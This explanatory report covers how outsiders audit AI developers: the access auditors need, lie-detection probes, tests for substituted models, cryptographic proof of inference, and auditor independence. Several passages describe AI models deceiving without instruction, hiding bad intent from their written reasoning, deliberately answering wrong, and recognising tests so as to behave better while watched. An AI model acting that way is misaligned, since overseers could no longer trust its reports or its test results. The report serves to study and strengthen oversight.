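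The dataset for each model contained about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 replies. The probe received the user's question and the model's reply, but not the hidden instructions. Depending on the level of access, it also received a summary of the word probabilities and the activations from up to six hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on 100 to 3,000 labeled replies and tested it on statements that were not in the training data.

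The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score most, by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. This is useful in negotiating access, because a developer that won't give access to the whole model might agree to share one layer.

More computing power made little difference. With 3,000 replies, a probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no special hardware, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

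On Mistral, an auditor without access to the model's hidden layers could match one with access to a single layer by collecting roughly ten times as many replies. A probe using one of the model's hidden layers and 100 labeled replies scored 0.849. A probe using only word probabilities scored 0.823 when trained on 560 replies and 0.856 when trained on 1,000.

The amount of data needed to make up for not having the hidden layer rises quickly. The probe scored 0.884 with 180 replies and the layer, and needed 3,000 replies to reach 0.883 without it. With 300 replies and the layer, it scored 0.899, which it did not reach without the layer at any amount of data tested. An auditor who had only the text of the replies reached just 0.798 with 3,000 of them.

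The other models differ widely in what the layer is worth. The scores below are averages over 64 runs with the largest probe.

| Model | 100 replies with one hidden layer | 3,000 replies with word probabilities only | Replies needed to replace the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.883 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000, if any number would do |
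| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000, if any number would do |

More varied data might have done better. By 3,000 replies, the researchers had used every statement available for training, so the last additions were mostly new replies to old statements. But the gap on Qwen is large, and if a developer offered extra queries instead of access to the hidden layer, they would be much less useful to an auditor of Qwen than to an auditor of Mistral. An auditor could not know this beforehand, because measuring how well extra queries replace the hidden layer requires access to that layer.

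### From the laboratory to a real audit

A good score in these experiments does not mean that an auditor with the same access could catch a real model lying. When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on other kinds of lies without retraining them, the average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The worst results came from a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question for a harmful purpose, such as building a biological weapon, and the model deliberately picks a wrong answer. Llama's detector scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than chance, though Qwen's scored 0.74. On Llama and Mistral, detectors that used only word probabilities did better on this test than those that also used the hidden layers. More training data slightly worsened results on average for detectors that used hidden layers.

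One plausible reason is that the detectors had partly learned to recognize when a model had been instructed to lie. In the cases that matter most to an auditor, a model deceives people without such an instruction, for reasons its developer didn't intend.

To train the probes, the researchers also needed to know which replies were lies and which responses someone had swapped, and few auditors have that information. The experiments on fairness and swapped answers also required more than a thousand similar models for training, while an auditor usually has only one. The classifiers in those experiments were tiny, and Goyal and colleagues caution that their curves do not represent every audit task. The exact trade-offs between access, data and computing probably won't hold more widely, but the finding that fairness audits depend mainly on queries likely will, because it follows from the definition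 of a fairness gap.

### What documents and staff can add

The answers to some questions about a model depend on what its developer did. In 2025 Anthropic examined whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic asked METR to check the argument.

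METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied mainly on documents and answers from Anthropic rather than new tests of the models. Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from earlier safety assessments. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not penalized the model during training for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning.

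That assumption matters because these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on being able to read it. If training punishes a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to deceive people without mentioning it in its reasoning. Because of an internal miscommunication, Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

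A follow-up question was enough to expose this mistake. Access to the model alone could hardly have done so, because the mistake concerned what the company's staff believed about the training.

The exchange also changed other parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

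This kind of evidence is reliable only if the company's answers are accurate. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's replies to the checklist, so that it could compare their accounts. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and that employee did not substantially contradict the company. The claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models was supported by Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into it, which METR could not directly verify. METR also could not publish the checklist answers, so readers can't check them.

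The review also took about ten weeks and a lot of cooperation. Anthropic repeated the arrangement when METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. A company that wanted to hide something could have answered vaguely or falsely, and METR would have had few ways to tell.

### What a critic can do from outside

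A journalist with an ordinary account has less access than the lowest level described in *Expanding External Access*. Evaluators at that level can test the model before release, switch off its safety filters, read its raw reasoning and try a version not trained to refuse requests. The journalist can test only the released product with its filters on, and limits on how fast he can send queries may keep him from collecting a large sample.

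For some purposes that doesn't matter. If a company says its chatbot never gives teenagers advice on extreme dieting, one authentic conversation containing such advice disproves the claim. He can also measure discrimination in a hiring tool if he can submit enough applications, which the calculation above estimated at about 3,000 for a gap of 8 points against a limit of 5.

Showing that a problem is absent or rare is much harder for him. Suppose he runs 3,000 randomly chosen conversations about dieting and finds no dangerous advice. He can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If teenagers had a million such conversations a day, the chatbot could still give dangerous advice in nearly a thousand of them. The estimate also covers only the kinds of conversation he sampled and is weak evidence about failures that need an unusual prompt.

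Other questions are nearly impossible for him to answer. He has no good way to tell whether the company is answering his queries with responses to different inputs. He can check a chatbot's statements against the facts, but the replies alone are weak evidence of whether a false statement is an honest mistake. He also can't learn from outputs what the developer intended, which Cen and Alur note is often important in deciding legal blame.

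Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had. Readers need this information most when an audit finds nothing wrong, because an auditor with only an ordinary user account may have shown only that the filters worked on the questions the auditor asked.

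## Checking that what the developer supplies is genuine

Deep access is of little use if the developer supplies the wrong material. An outsider given access by a developer usually assumes that she is testing the model the public uses, that the developer's software treats her questions like anyone else's, and that any data or logs she receives are complete. A research partner can often trust these assumptions because the company also wants to learn from the research, but an accountability auditor has to check them because the company may benefit if one is false. However, the best-documented failure happened in a research partnership and was apparently an honest mistake.

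### Half the users were missing

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave academics access to a very large Facebook dataset. For each link, the dataset recorded how many people had viewed, clicked and shared it, broken down by age, gender and political leaning. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that academics had used the data for two years to study how false information spreads. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its users there.

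This could badly distort a study. Suppose half of users were politically engaged and saw ten false stories a month, while the other half saw two. The true average would be six, but the dataset would show ten. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, reported that the error affected an unknown number of academic papers.

According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error when he found that the dataset did not match a public Facebook report on widely viewed content. Examining the dataset closely had not been enough to find it. A researcher named Allen had just published a paper on bias in the same data caused by a gap Facebook had disclosed, the omission of links that users had shared publicly fewer than 100 times.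 A few weeks later Allen had to write an addendum to that paper about the gap Facebook had not disclosed.

Giglietto was lucky that Facebook had published a second set of figures. An auditor who receives chat logs from an AI company can create her own check by sending messages containing distinctive phrases from accounts the company doesn't know about, then searching the logs for them. If she sent ten test messages and the company had dropped half of all conversations at random, the chance of finding all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. But Facebook's omission was not random. If the chat logs had the same omission and all ten of her accounts belonged to the politically engaged half, she would find nothing missing, so her test accounts need to be as varied as the real users.

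### A feed that changed during the study

Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran a more careful partnership around the 2020 US presidential election. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, seventeen academics worked with Meta's researchers on the understanding that they would publish whatever they found without interference. Meta did not pay them. The first four papers appeared in 2023. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), changing how the platforms selected posts greatly affected what people saw but did not sway their political attitudes.

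Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from the inside. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, he stood by his published conclusion that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". He also said, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, that Meta's researchers pushed to finish the experiments they expected to show small effects before the others. The results could therefore be accurate and Meta could still have influenced which ones the public heard about first.

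One experiment compared Facebook's usual news feed, in which an algorithm chooses the posts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues later reported that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, after the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes reduced the misinformation that people with the usual feed saw, so readers could have concluded that the algorithm limits misinformation in normal times, which the experiment had not tested.

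Facebook had spoken publicly about emergency measures around the election, and the comparison was still valid for those months. But anyone who audits a product over weeks or months needs a dated list of the changes the company made to it, and a right to ask about any that aren't listed.

### Which model is the public using?

AI developers can test many versions of a model and show outsiders only the best-performing one. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of visitors, who type a question and pick the better of two unnamed models' replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed data on two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

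Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a company that could discard the lower score would have gained four places. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, nine others ranked between the two. Their simulations also show a benefit, but the paper's figures for the size of that benefit are inconsistent, so the live tests are better evidence.

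Several of the authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that it tried to honor every developer's test requests and that a developer who submitted fewer models than a rival had not been treated unfairly. This response addresses the complaint about favoritism better than the one about discarded scores.

Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. This happened with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation and released a different one.

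A product's name can cover more than one model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters checked each question before it reached the model. If a filter flagged a question, Fable refused it or the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the problems this caused for independent testers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI measured 93 percent accuracy when it let Opus answer the flagged questions and 56 percent when it counted refusals as failures. Both numbers are correct, but readers need to know which one describes the product they use.

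Vals AI could at least tell when a filter had been triggered. Anthropic had originally planned to intervene without telling the user if they seemed to be developing a competing advanced language model. Fable would still reply, but Anthropic's software would make the reply less useful. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could use the same technique to make a model less honest on sensitive subjects, or to treat one group of users differently. Anthropic made the intervention visible after public criticism.

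Outsiders would have struggled to discover this restriction by testing. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. An auditor who sent questions typical of ordinary use would need about 10,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of triggering the restriction at least once, and she would see only one mediocre answer among thousands. The public learned about the restriction because Anthropic described it in the document it published with the model.

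### Comparing an official account with an undisclosed one

An auditor who suspects that a company gives her special treatment can test the product from both the official account the company gave her and an ordinary account it can't connect to her, though some companies' terms ban undisclosed accounts. She draws prompts at random from one large pool and divides them between the accounts, so the company can't link them by spotting identical questions. Graders then judge the replies without knowing which account they came from.

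She also has to decide how many prompts to send. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 2 percent on the official account and 5 percent on the ordinary one. The number needed per account is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which means that she accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With these rates,

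n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

She therefore needs about 1,170 prompts in all, and can expect roughly 12 harmful answers from the official account and 29 from the ordinary one. Even then, she has a one in five chance of missing the difference.

The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Harmful answers, official account | Harmful answers, ordinary account | Prompts needed per account |
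|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 5% | 585 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | about 6,070 |

A journalist could run the first two comparisons on an ordinary account, but the last two might exceed its limits. Someone also has to grade all the replies.

A difference between the accounts does not prove that the company cheated. Evaluators' accounts often have different filters by agreement, and companies routinely test new versions on some customers. The auditor should match the settings as closely as she can and then ask the company to explain any remaining difference. Finding no difference is also inconclusive, because the company may have identified the second account from its payment details or its unusual questions.

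The comparison fails if the model itself detects the test. During safety tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would do so on both accounts, so the auditor would measure the same misleadingly low rate twice. Her best protection is to use prompts that look like ordinary users' messages.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

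Other tests look for signs that a different model wrote the replies. Most were designed for a commercial problem. Many companies sell access to models that anyone can download, and a seller can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a hidden instruction to claim another identity often defeats this test. They also trained classifiers to recognize a model's writing style. Such classifiers can separate unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy, but they did no better than guessing when the substitute was a *quantized* copy, which stores the same model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The probabilities a model assigns to words were a stronger signal, but a seller can stop providing them. A seller can also send any suspected test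 question to the genuine model and answer everything else with the cheaper substitute.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test that uses ordinary questions, which a seller can't easily pick out, and needs only the text of the replies. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends about 200 prompts and saves the replies.
2. She runs her own copy of the advertised model over each reply and calculates how improbable that model finds each word.
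3. She combines the words into one score for the reply: z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. "Surprise" is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A reply that the advertised model wrote should usually score near zero.
4. Honest sellers use different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. She therefore finds the temperature that centers the scores of the whole batch on zero.
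5. She counts the replies that still score above 3, and flags the seller if there are more than honest copies of the model produce under a range of normal settings.

Adjusting the temperature removes differences that affect all the replies together. Replies from another model still stand out individually.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and it wrongly flagged each of them at most 7 percent of the time. They then simulated sellers who answered 10 percent of requests with another model. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, the test detected the substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even when a quarter of the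 replies came from the older model and the auditor sent 400 requests.

The more serious limitation for holding major developers to account is that the auditor needs her own copy of the model. She can download Qwen or Gemma, the models in these experiments, but not Claude or GPT-6. For a closed model, she can test only whether it has changed since an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested for changes by requesting the probabilities of a single word every hour from 189 services for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. With this cheap method, an auditor can learn that a company may have altered a model after an audit, but not whether the change made the model safer or more dangerous, or whether the version she first saw was the public one.

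Outsiders can also end up studying the wrong model if they buy access from unofficial resellers, perhaps because the developer doesn't serve their country or because they want to stay anonymous. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such resellers used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent when the researchers used it directly and about 37 percent through the resellers. A critic who publishes harmful answers obtained through a reseller might therefore blame a company whose model didn't produce them.

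### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

If the developer cooperates, an auditor may not have to infer the model's identity from its replies. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves mathematically that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect secret substitution and tampering. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). When the model answers a question, the developer uses the weights to compute a proof and sends it with the reply. The auditor's software checks the proof against the fingerprint. The proof, called a zkSNARK, reveals nothing about the weights, so the developer doesn't have to expose its trade secrets.

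Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. An auditor can check the proof for an exchange of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, it takes 70 to 95 times the computing time of running the model.

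No company would produce a proof for every reply, but an audit needs only a sample. Suppose a developer secretly answers a tenth of all requests with a cheaper model, and a rule lets the auditor choose 50 past replies at random and demand proof of each. The chance that all 50 came from the right model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. At the speed Anthropic reported, producing 50 proofs would take about 8 minutes on one high-end chip, and checking them about 14 minutes. The rule would have to count a missing proof as a failure and require the developer to keep the records needed to produce one.

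An option that takes less computation is to run the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which software it is running. Cai and colleagues found that such a system lost less than 3 percent of its total output when busy. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer still has to agree to install the system.

FlashProve is also not yet reliable enough to use in a dispute. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match, so a bug could cause a false proof to be accepted.

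Even a perfect proof would cover only the step from the model's input to its reply. It would expose a developer that had secretly altered the weights, but it would detect software that rewrote or replaced the user's question on the way to the model, as in the experiment on swapped answers, only if it also covered the exact text the model received. It could not reveal that the model had recognized a test or that someone had removed conversations from a log.

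The auditor also needs to know that the public gets the model with the same fingerprint, since a developer could prepare a valid fingerprint for a version that only evaluators use. If customers received proofs too, a journalist could check this without the company's help by comparing the fingerprint for the replies he receives with the one in the evaluator's report.

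## Who appoints and pays the evaluators

An evaluator with access to the right model may still soften her findings if the developer hired her, pays her and can replace her next year. Other industries have had this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how much it changes auditors' findings.

Raji and colleagues gathered much of this research in *Outsider Oversight* because they thought AI policymakers had ignored it. Many of the proposals they reviewed in 2022 relied on companies to audit themselves or hire an auditor. A company that sells software to the police will tend to check what the police care about, which may not be what worries the people under surveillance. Employees who find something unwelcome can also lose their jobs. The paper cites Google, which dismissed researchers who had criticized large language models. Proposals that allowed outside auditors often limited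 them to academics or federal agencies.

Government agencies can miss problems too. The US standards agency, NIST, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for everyone. After Gender Shades, an outside audit, found large differences in accuracy between groups, NIST tested for such differences and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

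### When the client picks the auditor

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields including finance, environmental protection, transport and health care. Every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Wherever companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors also had to be accredited. In 2022, AI auditors usually had neither a right of access nor accreditation.

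When drivers can choose who tests their car's emissions, they pick lenient inspectors and tend not to return to a station that fails them, so stations compete to be lenient.

The problem is worse if the auditor has something else to sell. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services passed more cars that should have failed. Accountants produced lower-quality audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron. Many people think its fear of losing those fees contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. However, one study found that the chance to sell other services had no effect on the quality of experts' reports for companies facing a takeover.

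Auditors also go easier on people they know. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Rotating auditors might help, but new ones need time to learn how a company works, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results. This trade-off is especially hard for embedded evaluators at AI companies, because they work alongside the people whose decisions they judge and need to understand those decisions well.

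Studies that only observe an existing market can't easily rule out other explanations. For example, stations with more to sell may also have had worse equipment. An experiment in India avoided this problem by changing the terms on which auditors worked.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. A plant that submitted no audit could have its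 water and electricity cut off.

The board, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements at most plants. Some auditors had evidently skipped some of them. The board did little with the reports because it didn't believe them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they designed with the board. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. According to 3ie, an organization that helped fund the research, 233 of them got the new system and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

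1. Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced *back-checks*, return visits in which it measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20 percent chance of a back-check.
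4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

The agencies also back-checked a random sample of the plants that had kept the old system, to find out how honestly auditors reported under it. These visits did not affect the auditors' pay.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29 percent of cases, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

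About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured emissions at all the plants. Average pollution at plants in the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest reason to cut emissions because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

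Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each of the new system's four parts contributed, because every plant in it got all four. They found weaker evidence, from outside the randomized comparison, that paying for accuracy in the second year helped on its own. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

A simple model shows what the Gujarat system changed. Suppose an honest but damaging report has a probability p of losing the auditor her client. She would then lose her future audit fees, F, and any other business she does with the client, B. If she softens the report instead, there is a probability q that someone finds out, which would cost her L in fines and lost work. If she cares only about money, she will soften the report when

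p(F + B) > qL

An auditor might expect $2 million in future audit fees and $20 million in other business from the same client. If an honest report has a 25 percent chance of losing her the client, it costs her an average of $5.5 million. If softening the report has a 10 percent chance of costing her $20 million, it costs her an average of $2 million, so she is better off financially if she softens it.

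She would do better to tell the truth if she had no other business with the client, because honesty would then cost her only $0.5 million. The same would be true if the chance of getting caught rose to 30 percent, because softening the report would then cost her $6 million.

Most auditors care about more than money, and some would report honestly whatever the financial consequences. The Gujarat system did not have to rely on their integrity, because a plant could not dismiss its auditor, which brought p close to zero, and the back-checks raised q.

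### From 473 plants to a few AI developers

The random draw in Gujarat needed many auditors who could do the same job, but few groups can evaluate the most advanced AI models. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has acknowledged that there may be too few AI evaluators and that they may lack resources and independence. Anthropic told the agency that people skilled in red teaming worked mostly inside private AI companies. If only four groups can evaluate a model and three have ties to its developer, a random draw that excludes those three will always pick the fourth.

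A regulator or independent board could choose the evaluator but let the developer strike one name from a list of qualified candidates, in case a group had ties to a competitor or poor security. The developer would probably strike the toughest group, but it could not choose the most lenient.

Back-checks also work less well in a small market. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it filed one false report at each of 15 plants, and each report had a 20 percent chance of a back-check, the team would have about a 4 percent chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding them all. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who softened two reports a year would have a 64 percent chance of avoiding a check on both. Reducing that to 4 percent would require rechecking about 80 percent of her reports. For a handful of important evaluations a year, it would be simpler to recheck them all.

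A correct AI evaluation is also harder to define. The agency in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same place. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, but many conclusions rest on judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from such evidence, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage each to guess what the other would say. A back-check could instead establish whether the evaluator ran the tests she reported and disclosed the results that went against her conclusion.

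A central pool is easier to copy, but developers would have to pay several years in advance or give up the right to withdraw. Otherwise, if five developers each paid a fifth of the money, any of them could respond to a damaging report by threatening to cut the evaluators' budget by 20 percent. A plan published by Tech Policy Press calls for an independently managed fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can run into antitrust law. Assessors would need a record of red teaming and strong security, and would use approved methods that could change over time. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran at first.

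Plants in Gujarat probably cut their pollution because they expected the board to receive accurate reports and knew it could shut plants down. An honest report on an AI model won't have that effect unless it reaches someone with similar power over the developer.

The rule that a plant could not replace its auditor is the part of the Gujarat system that applies best to AI evaluation. It would protect an AI evaluator even if only three others existed, and even if nobody could measure the evaluator's accuracy.

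### Taking the choice away from the developer

Raji's policy proposal, as Stanford HAI describes it, has three parts that would each move a decision from the company to someone else.

Under the proposal, people who thought an AI system had harmed them could report it to a national database, and regulators would use the reports to decide which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and people often don't know that an algorithm has made a decision about them. A regulator that simply counted complaints could overlook the people most at risk, so Raji and colleagues recommend adjusting for differences in who complains and asking minority groups for reports.

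An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. It could discipline auditors, make them rotate and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. It would be modeled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after Enron, to oversee the accounting firms that audit public companies. That board's inspections improved the quality of audits, partly because weaker firms left the market. A board could also make auditors more consistent. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, but a randomized trial found that training and peer review improved their accuracy. However, overly detailed standards can lead auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment.

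Certified auditors would also get their data through a regulator instead of negotiating with the company. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It already had a database of incidents, a way to vet auditors and powers to obtain information from companies.

Each part of the proposal is weak without the others. A certified auditor can't do much without data, and an auditor with excellent data may still soften her report if the company pays her. Raji and colleagues suggest that access may matter only when auditors are also independent. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone to account. An outside auditor may be no better than the company's own staff if the company chooses her, pays her and decides what she sees, and if her findings have few consequences. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their review of the evidence was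 selective and covered mainly the United States.

Auditors supported some of these ideas. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm audits and interviewed ten leading figures for *Who Audits the Auditors?* They recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards, and that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited. Raji and colleagues would open certification to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, since academics may prefer questions new to their field over those that matter most to the people affected.

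### When the company helps to write the questions

The 2021 audit of the hiring company pymetrics is a good test of whether safeguards can offset the influence of company funding. Pymetrics funded the study, but Wilson and colleagues disclosed their safeguards in the paper, chiefly that pymetrics staff did not write or alter the methods or results. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue kept more control over its audit by ORCAA, including the scope and any public communication of the results.

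Raji and colleagues still objected that pymetrics had helped frame the questions, which they thought compromised the auditors' independence. They also cited the audit as a case where a contract restricted what auditors could share, although the paper on the audit did report its method and results.

The audit was narrow, which is not a fault in itself. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions, such as whether a platform breaks a particular section of housing law, because an auditor can't give a clear answer to "Is there bias?" But a company that helps choose the question can pick one it expects to do well on. Software can select men and women at similar rates and still be bad at identifying who would do the job well. If a regulator or a group of job applicants had picked the questions, the same academics could have used the same methods and the result would have been more convincing.

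### Anthropic hires Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply it with embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. They can also observe models during training and talk directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

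Anthropic announced that it will pay for the work directly. In the same announcement, it said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that the companies would sell a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also set up a business group dedicated to Anthropic's technology. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic never complained, so B in the formula above is large.

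On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The signatories say that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They also want evaluators' funding to be secure after an unflattering report. The signatories included Daniel Ho, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, and the heads of several organizations that could get more work if companies followed the letter's advice.

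Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business, but it might pass the test that Anthropic published a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may not depend on Anthropic in that sense. But Arthur Andersen had other clients too, and the research on accountants and emissions stations suggests that an auditor's judgment can suffer well before the auditor depends on a client to survive.

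There are reasonable arguments for the deal. Accenture knows how large companies use AI, which a small research group may not. It has a reputation to protect, and its clients would blame it if Claude failed them. Anthropic was also open about the weakness of the funding arrangement, and it has not relied on Accenture alone. By October it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and was talking to others. If the choice in 2026 was between a paid evaluator and none, a paid one was probably better, as long as readers of its reports know about the other business.

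The table compares this arrangement with the earlier ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Other business between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Not the main problem |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | Matters less, since the plant can't dismiss the auditor |
| pymetrics audit | The company and the academics | The company | Company employees were co-authors |
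| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Staff training, joint products and a dedicated business group |

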